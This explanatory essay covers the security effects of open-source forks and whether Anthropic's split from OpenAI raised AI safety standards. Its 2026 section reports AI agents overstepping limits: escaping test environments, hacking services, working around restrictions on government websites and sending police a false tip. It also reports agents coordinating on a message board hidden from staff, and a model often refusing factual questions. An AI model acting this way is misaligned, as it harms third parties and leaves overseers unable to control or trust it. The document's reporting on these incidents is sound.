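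### How a fork differs from other splits

Founders who leave a company usually have to leave its designs and documents behind. An open-source licence lets people take everything with them, so a group that forks a project has a working product on its first day. Because starting a fork takes almost no work, even a small quarrel can divide a project. Most of the work comes later, because somebody has to maintain the copy for as long as people use it. The original project tends to keep the name, and many of its users never hear of the fork.

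After an open-source project splits, the two groups can still read each other's code. If one finds a flaw, the other can check its own copy and use the same fix. They can also merge the two versions again if the dispute ends while the code is still similar.

Licences limit this sharing. A permissive licence lets people reuse code on almost any terms, while a stricter one requires them to publish whatever they build with the code under the same conditions. Code can therefore move from the permissive project to the stricter one, but not back. Valkey kept the permissive licence that Redis abandoned, so Redis can copy Valkey's fixes, but Valkey's developers usually have to write their own version of anything that exists only in newer Redis code.

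### OpenBSD and OpenSSH

OpenBSD, the fork best known for its security, began with a dispute over a founder's conduct. Theo de Raadt was a founder of NetBSD, a free operating system, and on 20 December 1994 the other members of its core team asked him to resign. Glass (1994) announced the decision for the team in *Theo De Raadt*, blaming a "long history of rudeness towards and abuse of users and developers". Glass also praised de Raadt's work and said that the project would gladly accept more of his code.

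This account comes from the people who removed Theo de Raadt, and it does not mention security. According to Heise's *Commit by Theo de Raadt*, the NetBSD team withdrew his access to its servers and a long argument followed. He then copied NetBSD's code, and OpenBSD began on 18 October 1995.

OpenBSD first set itself apart by opening its code repository to the public, after de Raadt had lost access to his former project's. Anyone could read the code over the internet and follow each change, at a time when many projects published only occasional releases. The emphasis on security came later. By the project's own account, a team of six to twelve developers started reading the system's code file by file in the summer of 1996. They looked for any mistake, whether or not they could see how an attacker might use it, and when they found a new kind of mistake, they searched the rest of the code for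 others like it. The dispute that led to the most security-minded fork was therefore not about security, and it would have been a poor guide to the new project's strengths.

OpenBSD's website has long advertised that only two flaws would have let strangers break into a standard installation over the internet. The claim covers only that installation, which has most optional services switched off and so gives an attacker little to attack. That protects users, but it does not show that the rest of the code has few flaws. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) cites a study of about eight years of OpenBSD's history, in which flaws lasted more than two years on average before anyone found and repaired them, even though developers read the code carefully.

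OpenBSD has also invented protections that limit the damage from undiscovered flaws, and it keeps a dated list of them. One of these, RETGUARD, checks a function's return address, the record of where the program should continue when the function ends. Attackers often overwrite this address to take control of the program. The list is good evidence of sustained effort, but it doesn't show how many attacks the protections have stopped.

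Few people run OpenBSD, and its largest effect on security came through OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers over an encrypted connection. OpenSSH first appeared in OpenBSD in December 1999 and is itself a fork. Newer versions of the original SSH program had more restrictive licences, so OpenBSD's developers started from an old version that was still free. They also maintain an edition for other systems, which became standard on Linux and macOS, and a large share of the world's servers now depend on their work. NetBSD uses OpenSSH too, so it has benefited from the work of the co-founder it had removed.

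A program can lose some of its safeguards when it is adapted for another operating system. In July 2024 the security company Qualys announced a flaw in OpenSSH that could let a stranger take over a Linux server. OpenBSD was not vulnerable because in 2001 its developers had written a safer version of the logging function involved, while the Linux systems used an ordinary one.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

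OpenSSL encrypts a large part of the world's internet traffic. On 7 April 2014 its developers repaired Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions for two years. An attacker could send a server a short message, say that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

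Two groups forked OpenSSL within months. OpenBSD's developers made LibreSSL as a replacement for others to use. They had objected in particular that OpenSSL reused freed memory itself, which kept OpenBSD's protections from catching errors. Google made BoringSSL for its own products and told outsiders not to rely on it.

Both groups began by deleting code, mostly old encryption methods and support for systems they did not use. Blessing and colleagues treated these deletions as a natural experiment. They identified 59 flaws that were already in OpenSSL at the time of the fork but became known only after both new projects had published their code in mid-2014. They then checked by hand whether each flaw was still in the forks.

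| | OpenSSL | LibreSSL | BoringSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code removed by July 2014 | | About 60,000 of 269,000 | About 180,000 of 269,000 |
| Inherited flaws still present, out of 59 | 59 | 44 | 35 |
| Flaws in the US government's vulnerability database, 2010–2020 | 153 | 6 | 1 |

By deleting code, LibreSSL removed 15 flaws that its developers did not know about, and BoringSSL removed 24. Blessing and colleagues concluded that flaws disappear in proportion to the code removed. That fits LibreSSL, which lost 22% of the code and 25% of the flaws, but BoringSSL lost about two-thirds of the code and only 41% of the flaws. The lines BoringSSL deleted had contained about 0.13 of these flaws per thousand, and the lines it kept had about 0.39. The code that everyone needs may be harder to write, or researchers may search it more. Either way, removing unused features improves security less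 than the number of deleted lines suggests.

The benefit also shrank over time. All three libraries grew after 2014, and by 2020 LibreSSL was roughly as large as OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed became public.

The database mostly measures whether a project reports its flaws, and OpenSSL keeps an unusually careful list. This is part of the reason LibreSSL looks about 25 times as safe as OpenSSL in the last row of the table. Another is that the forks did not exist before 2014. LibreSSL had at least 44 flaws when it came out, but the database recorded six for it over the whole period. For BoringSSL the figures are 35 and one.

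The figure also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Blessing and colleagues compared four OpenSSL versions and found that the one that introduced Heartbleed had the most flaws per thousand new lines, 1.76 compared with 0.77 to 1.2 for the others. They suggest that this may partly reflect the sudden attention in 2014. A count of flaws also does not show how many attackers used them or how many other flaws remain undiscovered. The comparison of the 59 flaws avoids the reporting problem but leaves out any new flaws that the forks introduced.

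OpenSSL itself also improved. Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation had set up a fund, backed by large technology companies, that paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Blessing and colleagues cite later research that found the project following more of the practices that experts recommend. They also measured the complexity of its code by counting the independent routes a program can take through it. OpenSSL's score fell from 6.9 in 2014 to an average of 6.5 over recent versions, compared with 5.5 for LibreSSL and 3.8 for BoringSSL.

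It is hard to credit the forks with OpenSSL's recovery, because the funding came in response to Heartbleed and would probably have come without them. Their clearer contribution is that a new mistake in OpenSSL no longer affects everyone who uses this kind of software. This protection was weak at first because each fork still had most of the 59 old flaws, and so shared many mistakes with OpenSSL. It improves as the versions' code diverges.

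### Flaws that travel with copied code

A fork inherits its parent's undiscovered security flaws. When someone finds one and the parent publishes a patch, attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw in any fork that has not yet adopted it. If a parent publishes ten security patches a year and a fork takes 200 days to adopt each one, the fork will have, on average, between five and six publicly known, unpatched flaws at any time.

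Researchers can measure such delays in cryptocurrencies because many started as copies of Bitcoin or Ethereum. *Attack of the Clones* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2022) examined 592 cryptocurrency projects and identified at least 157 that were probably forks of Bitcoin. About a third of those had changed the code only slightly.

In *BlockScope*, Yi, Fang and colleagues (2022) checked 16 of the most popular forks, 11 of Bitcoin and five of Ethereum. They took 38 security fixes from the two originals and wrote a program that searched each fork for code resembling the unfixed version. The program found 101 flaws that nobody had reported in those forks, and the researchers found nine more by hand. Dogecoin, then worth more than $40 billion, had not fixed 16 of the 32 Bitcoin flaws they tested for. In five forks, they exploited a flaw that let a malicious link pass commands to the wallet program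 and, in the worst case, load an attacker's code. Bitcoin's developers had publicly reported that flaw in August 2019.

Only 41 of the 110 flaws were in the code at the time of the fork. Developers later introduced another 25 by copying faulty updates from the parent project, and the other 44 came from combinations of several changes. Staying close to the parent therefore carries risks too. Dogecoin and Zcash avoided one flaw, which let an attacker exhaust a computer's memory, because they had never adopted the update that introduced it.

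The forks that did repair their flaws often took a long time. Bitcoin released 80% of its repairs within 200 days of writing them. Of the six Bitcoin forks with enough repairs to compare, only DigiByte was similarly fast, followed by Qtum. The other four released fewer than 20% within 200 days. Ethereum's forks were faster, releasing about half of their repairs in around 100 days, though that result is based on only six flaws.

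Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, measured how long 47 Bitcoin repairs, most of them for security flaws, took to reach five other cryptocurrencies. The usual way of updating a fork overwrites the dates on its earlier changes, so they recovered the dates from an independent archive of GitHub activity. Typical delays ran from a few months to more than a year. DigiByte and Monacoin seemed to update on their own schedules, taking in repairs in batches regardless of urgency. A repair that Bitcoin's developers wrote in February 2014 reached both almost three years later.

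Yi and colleagues found Dash the slowest to adopt repairs and DigiByte the fastest, while Andreina and colleagues found Dash relatively quick. The two studies covered different repairs and timed them differently. Andreina and colleagues used the earliest sign that a repair had entered a fork's code, the choice most favorable to the forks, while Yi and colleagues counted the time until users could install it. The ranking of individual currencies is therefore unreliable, but both methods give delays of months or years.

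Andreina and colleagues recommend warning forks privately before publishing a flaw, which would shorten the period of danger. Bitcoin's developers repaired one serious flaw in September 2017 and kept its details secret until June 2019. Four of the five currencies had adopted the repair within about five months, but Dash did so only in November 2019, five months after the details became public. However, a secret is harder to keep as more projects learn it, and some projects do not respond to reports. Of the 110 flaws that Yi and colleagues reported, developers had repaired or accepted 40 by July 2022, acknowledged 34 and rejected four. They had not replied about the other 32, including all 11 reported to DigiByte.

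Developers were quicker to fix flaws that already had an official number in the public register. Dogecoin soon released a new version that fixed two of them and left others for later. Many projects keep their flaws out of the register, which makes their records look better and gives people who maintain forks of their code less reason to act.

### Redis and Valkey

Fixes have passed between the database Redis and its fork Valkey within days or weeks. Valkey's developers split from Redis in March 2024. In October 2025, Redis disclosed a flaw in the part of the program that runs scripts in the Lua language. A logged-in user could write a script that made the database keep using memory it had already released, and might then run any code on the server. Redis' *Security Advisory* (2025) gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The University of Hong Kong's alert, *Redis Critical Remote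 Code Execution Vulnerability Discovered After 13 Years*, lists both databases as affected. The flaw was 13 years old, so Valkey had inherited it.

Valkey had inherited a very serious flaw from Redis, but its users waited days for a fix instead of months. *CVE-2025-49844*, a notice from the hosting company Aiven, lists fixed versions of both databases. Aiven's Valkey customers could install theirs on 8 October, five days after the disclosure. Roy (2025), in *CVE-2025-49844 valkey*, recorded the flaw for Fedora, a version of Linux, which had fixed its Valkey package by 13 October.

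The next year, a fix passed in the opposite direction. When encryption is on, the database keeps a list of connections with unread data. As it handles each connection, it stores a reference to the next one. If the current connection sends a command that closes the next one, the database frees that connection's memory but then tries to use it. An attacker who has put data there in the meantime may be able to run code on the server.

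Valkey's developers found this flaw by searching their own code with AI models. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) describes how one model proposes possible flaws and a second argues against each. A person sees only the proposals that include a test that reliably crashes the program. By September 2026, the searches had found 34 real bugs in Valkey and its add-ons.

Valkey (2026) released the fix on 21 July. Redis fixed the same function on 17 August, according to *CVE-2026-81934*, a technical note on a software company's website. The two projects' flaws have different CVE numbers, and the records do not identify them as the same flaw. But OSV's *CVE-2026-56684*, for Valkey, and Debian's *CVE-2026-81934*, for Redis, name the same function and give matching descriptions of the error, and Redis had to fix versions older than the fork. Both projects had almost certainly carried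 the same mistake since before they separated.

Valkey's release notes had named the command an attacker would use, so for 27 days anybody could have read them and tried the same attack on Redis. Olson and colleagues do not say whether they warned Redis first. Lakhani (2026), in *Security Advisory*, wrote for Redis that the company knew of no attacks on its customers as of 27 August. Lakhani argued that the flaw was less severe than its initial score of 9.8 out of 10, because an attacker would need to log in with broad permissions and get the timing right. Redis has an interest in a lower score, but these conditions are specific, and Valkey also wrote in its notes that the attacker has to be logged in.

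Redis's users eventually benefited because a rival group had searched code that both projects shared. A second weapons laboratory was supposed to provide this kind of check, and here the rival could examine the work itself instead of arguing about it from outside. The same openness created the 27-day gap, which would have been smaller if the two projects had coordinated their releases.

Valkey's record also shows why a rising count of reported flaws can be good news. Olson and colleagues report five security advisories in the project's first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate more than tripled. It rose even though, over the same period, the project stopped issuing advisories for crashes that only a logged-in user can cause. Most of the flaws were old, but AI had made them easier for both Valkey's developers and outsiders to find. Three researchers independently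 reported the same bug within two weeks.

### Whether maintainers and users follow

Finding flaws improves security only if someone has time to fix them. Olson and colleagues say that Valkey depends on a few maintainers to check each report, write the fix and release it for every supported version. Olson works for Amazon's cloud business and Murphy for Google's, and few forks have maintainers with employers like these.

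OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, lost most of its outside developers to a fork. Oracle acquired the project when it bought Sun Microsystems in January 2010. That September, many of the volunteers, who distrusted Oracle's plans, set up a foundation and forked the code as LibreOffice. Oracle gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, in 2011, but most of the volunteers did not come back.

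In April 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw in the part of LibreOffice and OpenOffice that opened files from a Korean word processor. A malicious file could crash either program and perhaps run an attacker's code. LibreOffice released fixed versions that month. OpenOffice told its users to delete the faulty component and did not release a fixed version until October. The following year, the head of the committee that ran OpenOffice raised the possibility of closing it, because about half a dozen volunteers were maintaining it. OpenOffice also could not easily borrow code from LibreOffice, the larger project, because LibreOffice had a stricter licence and Apache's rules excluded such code.

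People who moved to LibreOffice got faster fixes. Millions of others kept downloading OpenOffice, whose name they knew, and in 2020 LibreOffice's foundation publicly asked the OpenOffice project to tell its users about LibreOffice. Without the fork, the developers who left might have stayed and kept OpenOffice well maintained, or Oracle might have driven them away from the software altogether. The fork improved security to the extent that users followed the developers to LibreOffice.

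Technical obstacles can also keep users where they are. LibreSSL's developers tried to make it a direct substitute for OpenSSL, and two Linux distributions, Alpine and Void, adopted it. Both later went back to OpenSSL because more and more software relied on features that LibreSSL lacked. BoringSSL avoided this problem because Google put it into Chrome and Android, so people who used those products switched without having to do anything.

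Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, split only temporarily. At the end of 2014, developers tired of slow releases and of control by Joyent, the company that ran the project, forked it as io.js. The fork had faster releases and used a much more recent version of V8, Google's JavaScript engine. In July 2015, both projects fixed a serious flaw in V8 within about a day of each other.

By then the two sides had already agreed to reunite under an independent foundation, and in September they released a combined version. The foundation gave the developers the say they had wanted, which removed the reason for the fork. At that point io.js was less than a year old and its code was still close to the original. The Elasticsearch fork, by contrast, was more than three years old and had Amazon behind it when its main grievance was settled, and it stayed separate. The reunited Node.js project also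 published a schedule of long-term support, so companies knew in advance how long each version would receive security fixes.

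## Whether a breakaway AI company can raise the standards of the others

Unlike open-source projects, AI companies keep their models and most of their code secret, so rivals cannot simply copy a careful company's fixes. The company can instead influence them by publishing its safety rules, showing that a precaution is affordable, or embarrassing companies that skip it. Anthropic's leaders hope for a race to the top, in which one careful competitor leads the others to adopt stricter safety practices.

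In a review of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had announced the policy in 2023 hoping to encourage other developers to introduce similar ones, which might become industry standards or shape laws.

The chance to raise other companies' standards would justify starting another AI company only if several things are true. Powerful AI has to be coming anyway, because otherwise it would be safer not to help build it. A careful company has to be unable to influence the leading developers without being one of them. Those developers have to copy its precautions, not just its documents. And the safety gained has to outweigh the danger of adding a competitor.

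### Whether powerful AI was coming anyway

Amodei has written that if models keep improving with more computing power for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has also written that legislation moves very slowly by comparison. In a 2025 essay he compared AI to a bus that nobody can stop but people can steer.

Critics reply that Amodei and his colleagues helped start the rapid progress in AI. In a book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao concluded that other companies and investors did not put huge sums into scaling up language models until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. If she is right, such fast progress was not inevitable in 2020, when Anthropic's founders were finishing GPT-3 and preparing to leave OpenAI.

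The belief became more plausible after ChatGPT. By early 2023 Google, Meta and several Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own models, so the absence of one company would have made less difference. Anthropic's founders had therefore acted on the belief when it was less plausible, and their earlier work helped make it true.

In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also blamed the companies for stalling regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic blames slow governments and says it still wants them to act. But in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, doubt that Anthropic has done enough. They write that if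 only regulation can stop companies from undercutting one another, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for it.

### Whether influence needs a place among the leaders

Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) why it stays at the frontier. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

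METR, a small non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is a counterexample to part of this, because it shows that a good argument can spread even when the group making it has no frontier model to sell. METR was among the first to promote the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted, and it published a general case for such policies a week after Anthropic's came out.

It is harder for outsiders to prove that a precaution works at scale. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It began using them in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable, which made it hard for rivals to argue that such screening was impractical.

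The problem with the argument is that any company can say its competitors are less careful and that it must therefore avoid any precaution that would make it fall behind.

### How the frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic called its version a Responsible Scaling Policy and grouped the precautions into AI Safety Levels. Models that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need the third level, ASL-3, which has stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

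| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Published the first framework, with a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Published its first framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published its first framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widened the exception for cases where rivals lack similar safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Said that its own precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
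| April 2025 | OpenAI | Said that it might relax its rules if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the promise to pause |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a pause in some training and began rewriting its framework |

Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and most did so more than a year later.

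Governments were also asking for these policies. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety practices, including their plans for scaling up responsibly. In its paper for the summit, OpenAI announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework and creating a team to run it. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by a third summit, in Paris in February 2025, and most of the frameworks not yet published appeared around that deadline. OpenAI (2025) presented its framework as part of its progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

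The Seoul promises have the same structure as Anthropic's policy, with thresholds, safeguards for each, and a commitment not to go ahead if the safeguards are inadequate. Officials may well have borrowed that structure. If so, Anthropic influenced the later companies through governments, which could ask all of them at once.

But Anthropic was not the only source of the idea. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other institutions, came out four months before Anthropic's policy. It proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide whether to continue training or release them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine features that recur in the companies' frameworks, including conditions for halting development. People who had worked together and read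 the same proposals could have arrived at many of these features separately.

Anthropic probably made safety frameworks appear sooner and influenced their form. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have written something similar eventually. Most of the other companies acted only after governments asked them to.

Anthropic says the frameworks have also informed laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to create and publish them. These laws apply to companies that would not have copied a rival voluntarily. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. A company can weaken its voluntary practices without breaking a law, and requiring it to publish a framework does not by itself make the framework strict.

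### What happened to the promise to pause

The promise to pause training would have been the most burdensome part of Anthropic's policy for rivals to copy. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 safety policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar exceptions within six months. They may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have been responding to the same competition.

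Anthropic also changed its rules as its models came close to triggering them. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop, having previously excluded only those under the influence of a state (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

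In 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change by removing the promise to pause, and it gave three reasons. First, a company that stopped alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead. Second, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial was still inconclusive. Third, nobody could yet meet the highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model.

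Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome requirements. One such threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did still examine the danger, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

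The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the change broke Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. They valued the new Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead with a model. But they warned that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

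Anthropic replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of progress.

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone.
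- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these would force a delay in a close race where some competitors are careful and others are not. More competitors make such a race more likely. If each rival independently had a 70% chance of adopting strong safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be 49% with two rivals but only 17% with five. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that is a statement of intent, like the promise it replaced.

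The third commitment is the closest any of these policies comes to putting a race to the top in writing. But Anthropic itself decides whether a rival's safeguard is better and how burdensome it would be to match.

### Outside ratings

Tegmark's institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade the companies. Anthropic has led it from the start, but its closest rivals have been catching up.

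| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

A race to the top would produce this pattern. But the graders changed their criteria between editions and relied heavily on what companies had published, so a company could improve its grade by disclosing more. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or lower in the December 2025 edition, so any copying had not spread far beyond the leaders. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people could not control. The grades came before Anthropic's 2026 policy and that summer's accidents.

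### Whether the founders sped up the field

Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 27%. If a breakaway with a 5% chance joins them, the total rises to about 31%, unless its example makes the others safer. To bring the total back to 27%, each of the other three would have to cut its own risk to about 8.5%. The changes they copy can be modest, but they have to reduce real risk, and by more if the extra competition also makes the three hurry.

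Critics say that Anthropic's founders had already sped up AI development before they left OpenAI. Several of them worked on research, published in January 2020, showing that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, while some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. The result was GPT-3, which prompted Google DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

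Anthropic's split from OpenAI did not cause any of this, but these events cast doubt on the strategy of getting ahead to gain time for safety. Anthropic's founders tried that at OpenAI, which began selling access to GPT-3 the same year it built the model.

The best evidence that the split itself sped up AI development is a November 2023 report in *The Atlantic* about ChatGPT. According to the report, OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic and told their staff to release one within weeks. If this is right, Anthropic provoked a rival even though it had held Claude back. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot soon anyway, so the split may have brought ChatGPT forward by only months.

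Anthropic replies that it tried not to speed up the field. It wrote in 2023 that, for this reason, it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, and it could point to its delay in releasing Claude. That defence was stronger when Anthropic was behind. By late 2026 it was among the leading developers, and its models put direct pressure on OpenAI and Google. If a company must be at the frontier to have influence, Anthropic's influence and the danger it adds to the race are likely to grow together.

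### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work in stages. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

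OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if the company has no plans to release it.

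Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this framework had committed OpenAI to pausing, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. This is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does when following it is expensive. If OpenAI wrote the framework partly because of Anthropic's example, then Anthropic helped to restrain the company it split from. But the hack alone might have caused a pause, and OpenAI took its first measures before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

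By then Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a 186-page report and said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* describes this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles and adds that neither company was stopping.

The contrast was smaller in practice than in the announcements. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), describes Anthropic's response to its own accidents. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic disclosed three in which its models had reached real systems because of misconfigured test networks. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training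 environments and paused non-essential training.

OpenAI also had more to fix. Its agents had worked together for months before the hack and left one another notes on a message board that the company's staff did not know about. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki page. A company may pause because it is more cautious than its rival or because it has more problems to fix.

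OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent assigned to search for information got round the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its latest models and announced this on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The quick alarm suggests that the safeguards from the summer were working better, although they had not contained the agent.

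In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. This case does not directly refute Anthropic's August assurance, which concerned its most capable models, but Anthropic gave that assurance without fully knowing what its models had been doing.

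By late October both OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their test environments off from the live internet. OpenAI described its version on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Each company acted after its own models had escaped, so accidents explain the change better than imitation does. It is also doubtful that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic when it proposed in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal resembles Anthropic's Risk Reports, but OpenAI says it took the approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

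### Cooperation between the two companies

The founders' quarrel has continued. In early 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had failed to reach, Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". Altman had recently called an Anthropic advertising campaign dishonest. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, asked how much anyone could expect the two rivals to cooperate on safety.

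Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless tested each other's models. In results published in August 2025, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure, up to 70% of the time in one set of tests, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. This is close to what the rival weapons laboratories were supposed to do for each other, and each company published some findings that were unfavorable to its own models. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have prevented a dangerous release.

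The accidents of 2026 made the companies more willing to talk about acting together. The frontier developers signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace across companies and countries. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued for joint action by developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. The company later proposed common limits that no developer would exceed without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal left open where the first limit would be and how a company could pass the check, according to the article *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

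On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Both brought their own switch to newer encryption standards forward to the first half of 2027.

Withholding the method took restraint, because either company could have won attention by publishing alone. But it was easier than slowing down would be, because neither had to give up a product, both would suffer if attackers learned the method, and the two findings came close enough together that neither company had a long lead to protect. The statement is good evidence that the companies still trusted each other enough after the split to keep a dangerous secret, but weaker evidence that they could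 agree on a pause.

### What audits could add

President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with leading companies on 29 September 2026, days after telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

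Voluntary copying has worked mainly among the companies that care how their safety record compares with Anthropic's. The accord adds Meta and SpaceX, whose AI business began as xAI, on the same terms as the leading companies. It could also replace some of the companies' accounts of themselves with outside assessments. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. The policy requires outside experts to judge the substance of a Risk Report only in limited circumstances, though the trust that helps to oversee the company can request such a review. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

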